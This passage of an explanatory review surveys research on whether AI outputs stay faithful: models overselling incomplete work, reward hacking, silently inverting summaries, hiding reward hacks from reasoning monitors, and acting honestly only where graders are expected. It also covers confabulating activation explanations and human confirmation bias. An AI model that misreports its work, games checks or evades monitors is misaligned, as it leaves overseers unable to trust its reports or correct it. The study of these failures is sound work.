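In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described a similar pattern in much more capable models in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Greenblatt had used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult tasks and found that they often oversold their work. In Greenblatt's view, they engage in *apparent-success-seeking*, trying to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other goals. They tended to skip the parts of a task that were hard to do and hard to check. When Greenblatt asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't, so missing information doesn't explain why they had oversold the work.

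Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. The observations cannot test this because they come from one person's use of finished models on unusually difficult work, but they fit the results of Wen and colleagues. Audits of agents' logs can show how common such false reports are.

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* accepts that these problems exist but interprets them as reflexes. A model pursuing approval should stop overselling once a user has made clear that they dislike it, yet the behaviour continues. Greenblatt's own account allows for this, since it attributes much of the behaviour to a mix of habits that did well in training. An overseer gets the same misleading report either way, but a habit may be easier to predict than a strategy that adapts to the reader.

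Training experiments have not settled whether models learn to seek apparent success. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding tasks with exploitable grading. Both learned to cheat and also cheated on new tasks with a different structure, but they showed essentially no bad behaviour in tests where they could not guess what would earn a reward. The researchers consider these results consistent with seeking apparent success, but also with habits that transfer only to similar tasks.

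### Documents that a model disagrees with

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied summaries directly in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words, that differed only in their central claim. Each document presented its claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. In one pair, for example, one study concluded that infants should sleep on their backs, as doctors advise, and the other that they should sleep on their stomachs.

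The models had to summarize each document in one sentence. An AI judge then compared the sentence with the document. On a sample of 100 outputs, its verdicts on faithfulness matched the majority vote of five people every time. The made-up examples below show how the scheme would classify summaries of the stomach-sleeping document.

| Response | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "A large study confirmed that infants should sleep on their stomachs." | Faithful |
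| The same sentence, with a separate note that doctors advise against this | Faithful, with an open disclaimer |
| "A study claims that infants should sleep on their stomachs." | Unfaithful: hedging |
| The first sentence, continuing "However, infants should sleep on their backs." | Unfaithful: added correction |
| "I can't summarize this document." | Unfaithful: refusal |
| "A large study confirmed that infants should sleep on their backs." | Unfaithful: silent inversion |

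The *faithfulness gap* is the share of summaries that are faithful when the model agrees with the claim, minus the share that are faithful when it disagrees. It isolates errors that depend on the model's own view, so a model that is careless about every document can have a gap of zero.

Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 model versions from eight families, and every one had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 points. Larger models generally had larger gaps. Llama 3.1, for example, had a gap of 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion. The gap was close to zero on contested political, moral and scientific questions, where the models probably had no firm view.

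The size of the gap is a poor measure of how badly a model would mislead someone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on the documents with harmful claims it usually failed by refusing (46.6%) and rarely by silent inversion (1.3%). Both failures count equally toward the gap, even though a reader who gets a refusal knows that there is no summary. An added "however" also counts as unfaithful and a separate note as faithful, although most readers would understand either.

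### How the gap grows during training

For the Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 families, the developers have published versions from several stages of training. The first stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, trains a model to imitate example responses. The second, *direct preference optimization* or DPO, learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For a preferred response *w* and a rejected response *l* to the same request, it minimizes

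*−log σ(β · [log(P(w)/P₀(w)) − log(P(l)/P₀(l))])*

where *P* is the probability that the model gives a response, *P₀* is that probability before the stage began, *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly the stage holds the model near its starting point. Minimizing this makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The formula has no term for faithfulness, which affects training only if it influenced which response the rater preferred.

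The gap rose from 6.3 points after supervised fine-tuning to 26.1 after DPO for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3 model, from 4.2 to 31.2 for the 70-billion-parameter version, and from 5.0 to 11.3 for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model. A third stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, did not close the gap in any family.

The kind of failure matters more to a reader. The larger Tulu-3 model's results changed on summaries of documents with harmful or false claims about health, science or social groups.

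| | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 90.9% | 36.3% |
| Hedged | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| Silently inverted | 6.2% | 46.9% |

In these figures, silent inversion became far more common after DPO, but hedging was rare to begin with and also became slightly more common. The results therefore don't fit Zahraei and colleagues' description of a shift from visible hedging to silent inversion.

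They suggest that raters who wanted harmless answers had rejected faithful summaries of harmful documents. The evidence for this is mixed. When they trained their own models without safety data, faithfulness on the harmful documents improved by 7.5 points after DPO, but the overall gap fell only from 21.8 points to 20.2. The Tulu-3 developers' reward model also scored the faithful summary higher in 78.6% of pairs about harmful claims, compared with 97.4% for contested questions. The reward for faithfulness was therefore weaker where the models were least faithful, but the reward model did not generally favour distortion. The study also cannot separate the effect of DPO as a method from the effect of the preference data.

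The formal style of the invented studies probably made silent inversion more common. In a test with 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, seven models were unfaithful to 37% to 46% of the posts when asked for a plain summary. But only 2 of 4,592 responses across all conditions silently inverted the claim, and most of the unfaithful responses hedged. The posts asserted their claims less forcefully than the invented studies did, which may have made the models less likely to reverse them.

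### Whether models should correct misinformation

The scheme accepts a faithful summary with a separate disclaimer, which allows for the reasonable objection that a model should not repeat dangerous advice about infants. Gemma-3 27B responded to 24.4% of the harmful documents in this way, so a model can report a claim and openly disagree with it. Zahraei and colleagues also limit their criticism to requests for a summary. If a parent asks how to put a baby to bed, the model should give sound advice whatever a document says.

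Silent correction does the most harm when the reader needs to know that a document is wrong. A health official who uses AI summaries to find dangerous leaflets would miss the one that recommends stomach sleeping, because its summary would say that it recommends sleeping on the back. An overseer could likewise miss an instruction in an agent's log if it was so objectionable that the summarizing model replaced it with a harmless one.

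Asking for a faithful summary does not reliably produce one. Instructing models to report only what the document stated, without adding knowledge or opinion, improved faithfulness in most models but reduced it in 5 of 15. Gemma-3 12B had often added disclaimers when summarizing documents about social groups. The instruction ruled these out, and the model's faithfulness on those documents fell by 26.3 points.

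Asking a model to reason in writing before it summarized often made the results worse too. The gap for the larger Llama model rose from 26.1 points to 40.7. When GPT-4o changed a claim, its reasoning usually discussed the document's structure or style and never mentioned the change, so reading it would not have warned an overseer.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

Training can also remove such warnings from a model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A small training run, not part of any production model, put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google looked for *reward hacks*, which earn a high score without doing the task as intended, such as a program that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers.

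During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, and solutions with the typical features of a hack became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, of which 11 were silent, there were 126 at the end, of which 46 were silent. Someone who monitored the model by searching its reasoning for talk of hacking would have seen the count fall from 89 to 80 while the total rose. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end, so the pressure had made this kind of monitoring less reliable but not useless.

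In a comparable run after Google had stopped exposing the reasoning to this pressure, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The pressure was therefore probably why the model had mentioned them less and less.

### Changing the reward

The restoration theorem applies to every program that works from the same degraded image, whatever its designers reward. In these experiments, however, the loss of faithfulness depended on the reward, so a different reward could avoid at least part of it. Wen and colleagues' models misled raters much less when rewarded for correct answers. Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt their preference pairs so that faithful summaries of disputed claims were preferred, then repeated only the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7. It had been 9.7 before DPO in their similar run with the original pairs, so the new pairs seem to have prevented nearly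 all of the increase from that stage, but they did not remove the existing gap.

Developers can improve the reward without checking every report. Suppose the developers of the agent that skips files compare a random 30% of its reports with the log, and penalize false claims of full coverage so heavily that checking every report would divide the exponential factor by 1,000. Checking 30% divides it by about 8, which more than cancels the raters' preference for complete-sounding reviews. After training, the agent will claim full coverage about 9% of the time instead of 43%.

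This depends on having a record to check against. Wen and colleagues could reward correctness because their tasks had answer keys, and developers can similarly use a log to check claims about files. For the tasks that worry Greenblatt, where even experts may disagree about whether the work is good, developers may have nothing better than a rater's impression.

The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot tell which reports will be checked. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks a grader wants. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain feature *f*, such as a particular way of writing loops in code, and that another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite. The second copy learned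 the reverse. The *grader gap* is

*rate of f in the first copy − rate of f in the second copy*

If the first copy used the feature 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points toward the grader's preference. Comparing the copies helps rule out that the articles merely made the feature more familiar.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow during training. They then used invented documents about whether graders reward honesty or completing the task at any cost. In one scenario, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for its task. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. In both scenarios, the late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed graders reward than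 the early version's did.

Safety training might have reduced this effect, and the released o3 may behave differently. But if the effect persists in a finished model, rewarding faithful reports could teach the model to be faithful only where it predicts that someone will check.

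## Experiments that train explanations for reconstruction

Preference training rewards text that pleases a rater, but one newer kind of AI-written explanation is trained without a rater. It describes a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes between reading its input and producing its next word. During training, each description is rewarded for how accurately a second model can rebuild the numbers from it, regardless of whether its sentences are true. These experiments therefore come close to directly testing whether training for accurate reconstruction also makes the descriptions true.

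### The round trip

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An autoencoder compresses its input and then rebuilds it, and in an NLA the compressed form is English. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one activation *h*, inserted into a fixed prompt as if it were a word, and writes a few short passages about it. The *reconstructor* receives only those passages, *z*, and outputs an estimate *ĥ(z)* of the activation.

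In each training step, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch. Each description earns the reward

*r(h, z) = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²*

which is the squared error with its sign reversed. The verbalizer then becomes more likely to write the kind of description that scored well, and the reconstructor adjusts to make smaller errors on the new descriptions. The usual measure of progress is the *fraction of variance explained*,

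*FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²*

where *h̄* is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives a mean squared error of 0.8 and the NLA gives 0.2, the FVE is 0.75. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Gibberish would earn the same reward if the reconstructor could decode it, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE rose. Two measures keep the descriptions in readable English. Before the main training, both copies learn from short summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a given text. This warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its starting point, as in preference training.

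### Useful descriptions with invented details

The descriptions helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples. They then found examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

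In another test, the model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited a description to mention a mouse instead, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then changed its rhyme as intended, usually to "mouse" or "house". The description therefore contained information about what the model was going to write.

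Anthropic also tested NLAs on a model that it had trained to have a hidden motivation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor with NLAs but no access to the training data identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from models that conceal a secret word. An NLA described the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, and this revealed the word for most of the models.

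The same descriptions contain many *confabulations*, specific claims that the source does not support. One description of the couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Another description, of a text about Korean historical records, named a Korean royal chronicle as a source, but the text never mentioned that chronicle. The descriptions were right more often about a text's general theme than about its details.

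Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the descriptions became more informative and worse written. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which gave them some reason to expect fewer false claims. But false claims related to the text helped more than unrelated ones. For example, naming the wrong king from the right dynasty still indicates roughly what the text is about. The researchers therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and try to confirm what they find by other methods.

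### Three judges

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs for three open models and measured usefulness, truth and writing separately. One AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, played three judges who saw different material:

- The utility judge saw only the description and answered questions about the original text, such as its topic or which of ten passages came next.
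- The source-support judge saw the description and the text, and scored the description claim by claim.
- The writing judge saw only the description and counted passages that were unclear, repetitive or inconsistent.

One source text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names. The source-support judge marked these names as contradicting the text, and the writing judge marked them as contradicting each other.

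Lek and colleagues combined two of the measures in an index,

*I(t) = ½ [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)]*

where *R* is the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted, *D* is the number of writing defects per description, and time 0 is the end of the warm start. The correlation between this index and the FVE during training was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B.

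These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each comes from successive versions of one NLA, and any two quantities that rise during a training run will correlate. Writing defects also probably account for most of the index's rise. They at least roughly doubled, increasing by 0.71 to 1.00 per description to around 1.5, while the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose by at most 11 percentage points from an already high level.

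In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted. Yet the utility judge, using the same descriptions, picked the right continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

A judge could do well on such questions by knowing only the topic, so Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that gave different answers to the same question. For example, one text might say that Alice lent Bob a book and the other that Bob lent Alice a book. Without a description, the judge could only guess. With the right description, the judge typically gave the correct answer a probability of 60% to 67% after the warm start, and 68% to 82% later in training. The descriptions had gained specific information, but the share of their claims that was false or unsupported had not fallen.

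### Why false claims survive training

Training removes some false statements. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an initialization study in which researchers altered the summaries used to warm-start a Qwen2.5-7B NLA. In one run, they ended every summary with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer stopped writing this within 100 training steps. Descriptions have a length limit, and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping to reconstruct any particular one.

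In another run, Claude wrote summaries that were related to the text but false. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the 0.70 of an NLA with a normal warm start, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. The study counts a claim as "plausible" if it is true of the text, whether or not a reader would find it convincing. In the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. The study used one small model with a small training set, and its judge differed from the one Lek and colleagues used, so its exact percentages are not comparable with theirs.

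The two NLAs could perform so similarly partly because much of the reconstruction depends on a small part of the description. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the final passage of each summary, the one about the last word, still reached an FVE of 0.67. The other passages could therefore be wrong without much effect on the reconstruction.

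Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims in a released NLA's descriptions. Changing a single specific claim to a false alternative noticeably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of the claims, though the true share is probably higher because the test can miss claims that matter. Paraphrasing a description did little harm, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction, which suggests that the general subject matters much more for reconstruction than the details.

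False claims can also be useful to the reconstructor. Dingeto trained small NLAs on template stories, where every fact that an activation could contain was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor relied on. A reconstructor that had not trained with that verbalizer could still use the true claims but could make little use of the coded wording.

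### Identifying a state without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that this weakness is built into the test. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the second explains what it does. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, someone could delete the second without lowering the score. They could also replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, as long as the new wording did not make the reconstruction less accurate.

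Checking the second part requires changing the model's state. In earlier work, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced an internal feature representing Texas with one representing California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. If the feature had not had the role they thought it had, the answer should not have changed in that way.

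In the rabbit experiment, the evidence came from the change in what the model wrote when the rabbit-related words in a description were edited. The reconstruction score alone would not have provided that evidence, so the experiment does not answer this objection. A comparable check is much harder for a claim that a model believes it is being tested, because nobody can observe the belief. An experiment can show that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use without showing that the state is a belief. The paper proposes reporting the identifying and explanatory parts of a description separately and labelling untested explanations as hypotheses.

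Denamganaï proved a more general limit. Let *V* be the verbalizer, *R* the reconstructor and *σ* any reversible rewriting of the descriptions, such as swapping "trademark" and "copyright" wherever they occur. If the verbalizer applies the rewriting and the reconstructor undoes it, then

*(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V*

and every reconstruction score stays the same. A person who takes the words at face value, however, will now think that a conversation about trademarks concerned copyright. No reconstruction score can therefore guarantee that a reader learns the truth. The proof does not show that training actually produces such rewritings, and the warm start in ordinary English probably makes extreme ones unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstruction. That rules out codes that depend on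 exact wording, but a consistent swap of two meanings might survive translation.

Denamganaï then tested what readers could learn from the released NLAs. An AI judge read a description of one activation near the end of a conversation and had to pick the true account of that conversation from a list. A score of 0% meant the judge did no better than with a description from an unrelated conversation, and 100% meant a perfect result. When the false accounts differed from the true one in only one or two claims, the judge scored 12% with descriptions for Qwen and about 25% with those for Gemma. With the transcript, it scored at least 92%. The judge found it much easier to tell which conversation an account came from, scoring 58% to 74% for Qwen, depending on the method.

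An overseer would normally have the transcript, so NLAs are most valuable for facts that the transcript does not establish. Denamganaï tested one such fact, whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A simple classifier could detect this from the activation, but the verbalizer's descriptions of the same activation never mentioned the hint.

### Changing what training rewards

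Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to squared error, which rewards a description only if it improves the reconstructor's best single guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the two that remain are opposites and average to zero. Any single guess then has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no description.

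Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor both the description and a noisy version of the activation, and has it remove the noise. If the noisy version could have come from either east or north, the description "east or west" rules out north. Averaged over many levels of noise, the reward for this description is about log 2, or one bit, which is the information gained by halving the possibilities.

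| Model | Reward | Right continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Squared error | 97.6% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 96.6% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Squared error | 96.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 96.2% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Squared error | 96.0% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
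| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 95.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

With Flow-NLA, the share of bad claims stayed near or below its level after the warm start, and writing defects grew by at most about 0.3 per description. Most claims still lacked support. Neither the new reward nor the old one depends on whether the claims are true. Lek and colleagues also caution that other differences between the runs may have contributed to the improvement.

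A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added an AI judge that rewarded claims it could verify and penalized those it could show to be false. When they used the judge throughout a long training run, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged, presumably because a vague claim is less likely to be false. They therefore used it only for 50 extra steps after the usual 500. The claims became substantially more accurate, and the only clear loss was that the descriptions less often mentioned concepts the researchers had inserted into the model's activations.

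Bazzani and Mossing also found that more training for reconstruction can make descriptions less useful. They tested whether descriptions mentioned a plausible technique for a mathematics problem that the model had answered without written working, and whether descriptions revealed the period of a book. Descriptions got better at both during the first 100 steps and then got worse, even as reconstruction kept improving. Stopping early would not solve this in general, because descriptions kept getting better at revealing a secret word for most of the run.

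Dingeto changed the model under study instead of the NLA. The method, *decodability supervision*, adds small predictors to that model's training. They must read chosen facts from its activations, which pushes the model to store those facts in an easily readable form. In the template stories, explanations from new NLAs then gave the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

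The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. When a description named words from the text, it was right 44% of the time, up from 6% without the method. A separate classifier that read the activation directly was more reliable, ranking a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the method. An overseer would do better to check the description against the classifier than to trust the description alone. But the method covers only facts that the developers choose in advance, and it can't be added to a finished model without further training. It also shows only that an activation contains a fact, not that the model uses it.

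### Recoverable information and true sentences

An NLA's description can contain a lot of recoverable information but few true sentences. The reconstructor learns the verbalizer's consistent errors during training and can correct for them. The utility judge had no such training, but it only had to choose among fixed answers, and a wrong detail on the right subject was often enough to identify the right one. An overseer who reads the description as a report has neither the training nor the fixed answers, and may believe the wrong detail.

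This limits the comparison with image restoration, where distortion and perceptual quality are both properties of the restored picture. In an NLA, accuracy is a property of the rebuilt activation, and the prose is a code that carries information from one model to the other. The experiments show that rewarding a text for the information it carries does not make its sentences true. They do not show plausibility increasing at the expense of faithfulness, because the training does not reward the prose for seeming natural or persuasive, and the quality of the prose fell as reconstruction improved.

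The rates of false claims are also hard to interpret, because the researchers checked the descriptions against the text the model had read, which is only a proxy for its internal state. A model reading about a dynasty might well represent a king whom the text never names, and a description that mentioned him would count as a confabulation even though it was accurate about the state. A claim that matches the text may also reveal nothing about what the model is doing with that text. The source-support judge in the study by Lek and colleagues left out claims about hidden computation, although an overseer would most want to check those.

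Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction necessarily increases confabulation. Nobody has proved a minimum rate of false claims for a given FVE, and the improvements from Flow-NLA and from a brief reward for true claims suggest that at least some confabulation is avoidable.

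## Experiments on what human readers notice

An unfaithful sentence does less harm if the reader catches it. Yet even people who compare summaries with their sources often accept a summary that contains an error, and researchers usually treat these people's verdicts as the correct answers. One unsupported sentence should be enough to fail a summary, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found in *Averaging Bias* that human verdicts often reflect how well the sentences are supported on average.

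### One false sentence among true ones

Suppose a summary of the billing review has three sentences: "The agent opened 11 files. It found a rounding error in one. The rest of the program is sound." The record supports the first two sentences, which score 1, but not the last, which scores 0. The minimum score is 0, so a strict annotator rejects the summary. The mean is 0.67, so an annotator who judges by overall impression accepts it. The two annotators disagree only about summaries that are partly right. If all three sentences were false, for example, the minimum and the mean would both be 0, and both annotators would reject the summary.

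Most benchmarks record a single human verdict per summary, so Zhang and colleagues had five open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, judge every sentence in four benchmarks. They then checked whether the human verdicts correlated better with the minimum or the mean of each model's sentence scores.

| Benchmark | Sentences per summary | Judges for which the mean fitted better | Accepted summaries in which all five judges flagged a sentence | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
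|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 3.6 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

For the largest judge, the correlations on HaluEval were 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum. On AggreFact-CNN they were 0.41 and 0.39, a difference well within the margin of error. Simulations showed that such small differences don't rule out the bias, since on DiverSumm the two correlations could be equal even if 40% of the human verdicts followed the mean.

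The judges' own mistakes could also favour the mean over the minimum. If a judge wrongly flagged 10% of sentences at random, 27% of perfectly faithful three-sentence summaries would get a minimum score of 0, while their mean scores would fall only to 0.9 on average. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many mistakes the test could tolerate on each benchmark, then labelled 492 sentences by hand. All five judges made fewer mistakes than the limit.

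The last column of the table comes from a manual review of up to 25 summaries per benchmark that people had accepted but all five judges had flagged. The confirmed errors show that people accepted false sentences, but some counts are very small. The percentages cover only flagged sentences, so they are not error rates for accepted summaries in general. Some of the errors, especially in HaluEval, were scraps of website navigation text, which a reader might reasonably ignore.

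The verdicts don't show whether annotators missed the false sentences or noticed them and thought them minor. Being lenient about a minor slip makes sense for a news summary. In the billing review, however, the manager's decision depends on the false sentence, and averaging gives it no more weight than the others. Because researchers rank automatic checkers by their agreement with human verdicts, the same bias can place a checker that averages above one that applies the strict rule correctly.

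### Checking an answer after seeing it

These annotators had the source, but overseers often have to find their own evidence, and they usually know the model's conclusion before they start. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do in this position. They told participants that a model was usually but not always right, and chose questions so that it was right on 75% of them. Each question had two possible answers and required specialist knowledge of medicine, law or Lojban, an invented language.

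In the first study, 192 people from an online recruitment site answered four questions each. They gave their initial view as a probability, questioned GPT-3.5 freely, and then gave a final probability. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Overall accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after the conversations, but the model alone would have scored 75%.

Participants showed some ability to tell when the model was wrong. The average shift towards its answer would raise someone's confidence in that answer from 50% to 82% when the model was right, and to 69% when it was wrong. Each participant had one question that the model had initially got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants still ended with the right answer. In 20 of these cases, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, the participant had got the model to contradict itself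 or had worked out the answer from its replies. Looking for contradictions works less well when a false account is consistent, and after preference training, the arguments that misled raters were more consistent than before.

Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Participants who read them relied on the model less and did better on the questions it got wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

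The second study gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%.

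After their research, participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This was also true of a later batch of participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The list made people less willing to accept GPT-4's right answers but no less willing to accept its wrong ones. The list itself may have been part of the problem, since specialists thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to help a non-expert.

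Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Participants may have become surer whenever they verified any part of an answer, even a part unrelated to the mistake. Another possible explanation is that the questions GPT-4 got wrong were also ones where a web search misleads non-specialists.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%, so seeing the answer may not have lowered accuracy overall. But the group was very small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Its scores also varied widely. Two people scored 90% and 88%, better than any of the 106 freelancers, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

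Checking a report against a complete log should be easier than the freelancers' task, so their results are more relevant to overseers who have to judge the quality of the work itself.

### Summaries that people read first

A summary can also change people's opinions even when they give it little credit. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured this by asking 278 American adults to imagine buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary of its Amazon reviews or four customer reviews, and once more after reading the other.

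The researchers wrote a positive and a negative version of each summary by reversing its verdicts, so it contradicted the reviews half the time. They measured influence as

*influence = (rating after − rating before) × v*

where *v* is 1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one. If someone's rating fell from 4 to 2 after a negative summary, the influence was 2.

On average, reading a summary moved people's attitude to a product by 0.64 points toward the summary's verdict, and negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. The estimated shift was about 0.89 points when people read the summary before the reviews and 0.39 when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second, and when the summary and reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews.

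Reading the source can therefore correct a first impression, which is mildly encouraging for oversight. But these participants had only four reviews to read, and the survey showed the reviews to everyone. An overseer must choose to open the log, and a reassuring summary gives them less reason to.

Participants also ranked the description, summary and reviews by how helpful they found them. In about 28% of cases, the summary had moved a person's rating more than the reviews had, but the person ranked the reviews as more helpful. The reverse happened in about 5% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries. This exploratory result is not conclusive, because someone can know that a text swayed them and still consider it unhelpful. If this conclusion is right, warnings that make people more sceptical of AI may not help much, since these participants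 already ranked the reviews as more helpful.

### What people say about trust

Trust ratings measure something different from influence or the ability to detect errors. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people, mainly software engineering students and researchers, spent about 15 minutes using a system that drafts scientific literature reviews. The system pauses at three points for the user to approve its work, but a single confirmation is enough to continue.

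Afterwards, 22 of the 63 people (34.9%) rated their trust in the system's summaries and reports "without additional human checking" at 4 or 5 out of 5. Another 19 rated it 1 or 2. People who expected to save more time tended to report more trust, but the correlation was modest (0.30).

Islam and colleagues did not measure how accurate the system's output was, so the high ratings may have been justified. They also did not observe whether participants checked anything. Some participants may have taken "additional" to mean checking beyond the three required approvals. Still, the ratings suggest that requiring approval does not convince every user that the output needs checking.

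In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 Americans. Many said they check AI output, for example by comparing it with other online sources. Self-reports can overstate how often people check, and they don't show how many mistakes people find.

### Expert readers

The shoppers and online participants had no special training in checking AI output, so their results are weak evidence about professional auditors. Two studies of more expert readers had mixed results, but neither planted errors for the readers to find.

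For *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 people with expertise in machine learning, most of whom had or were working towards a doctorate. The participants read abstracts of research papers in three versions: the original, one edited by a small Llama model, and one the model had written from the full paper. About half the participants had to guess which version they were reading. They were right in 35 of 98 cases, about as often as expected by chance, and recognised only 3 of the 33 abstracts written entirely by the model.

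These readers therefore found the model's abstracts about as natural as the authors' own, but the study did not test whether readers could find errors in them. Participants who knew how each version was written reported more trust in all three, and 55% of them preferred the edited version, while those who did not know had no clear preference. Plausibility can therefore depend on what readers know about a text's origin as well as on the text itself.

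Medical specialists did better at recognising a colleague's work. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists with an average of 22 years' medical experience each wrote a short review of the research on one clinical question. For each of five other questions, they then graded four unlabelled reviews, one by a colleague and three by AI systems that searched the medical literature. The specialists identified their colleague's review 64% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

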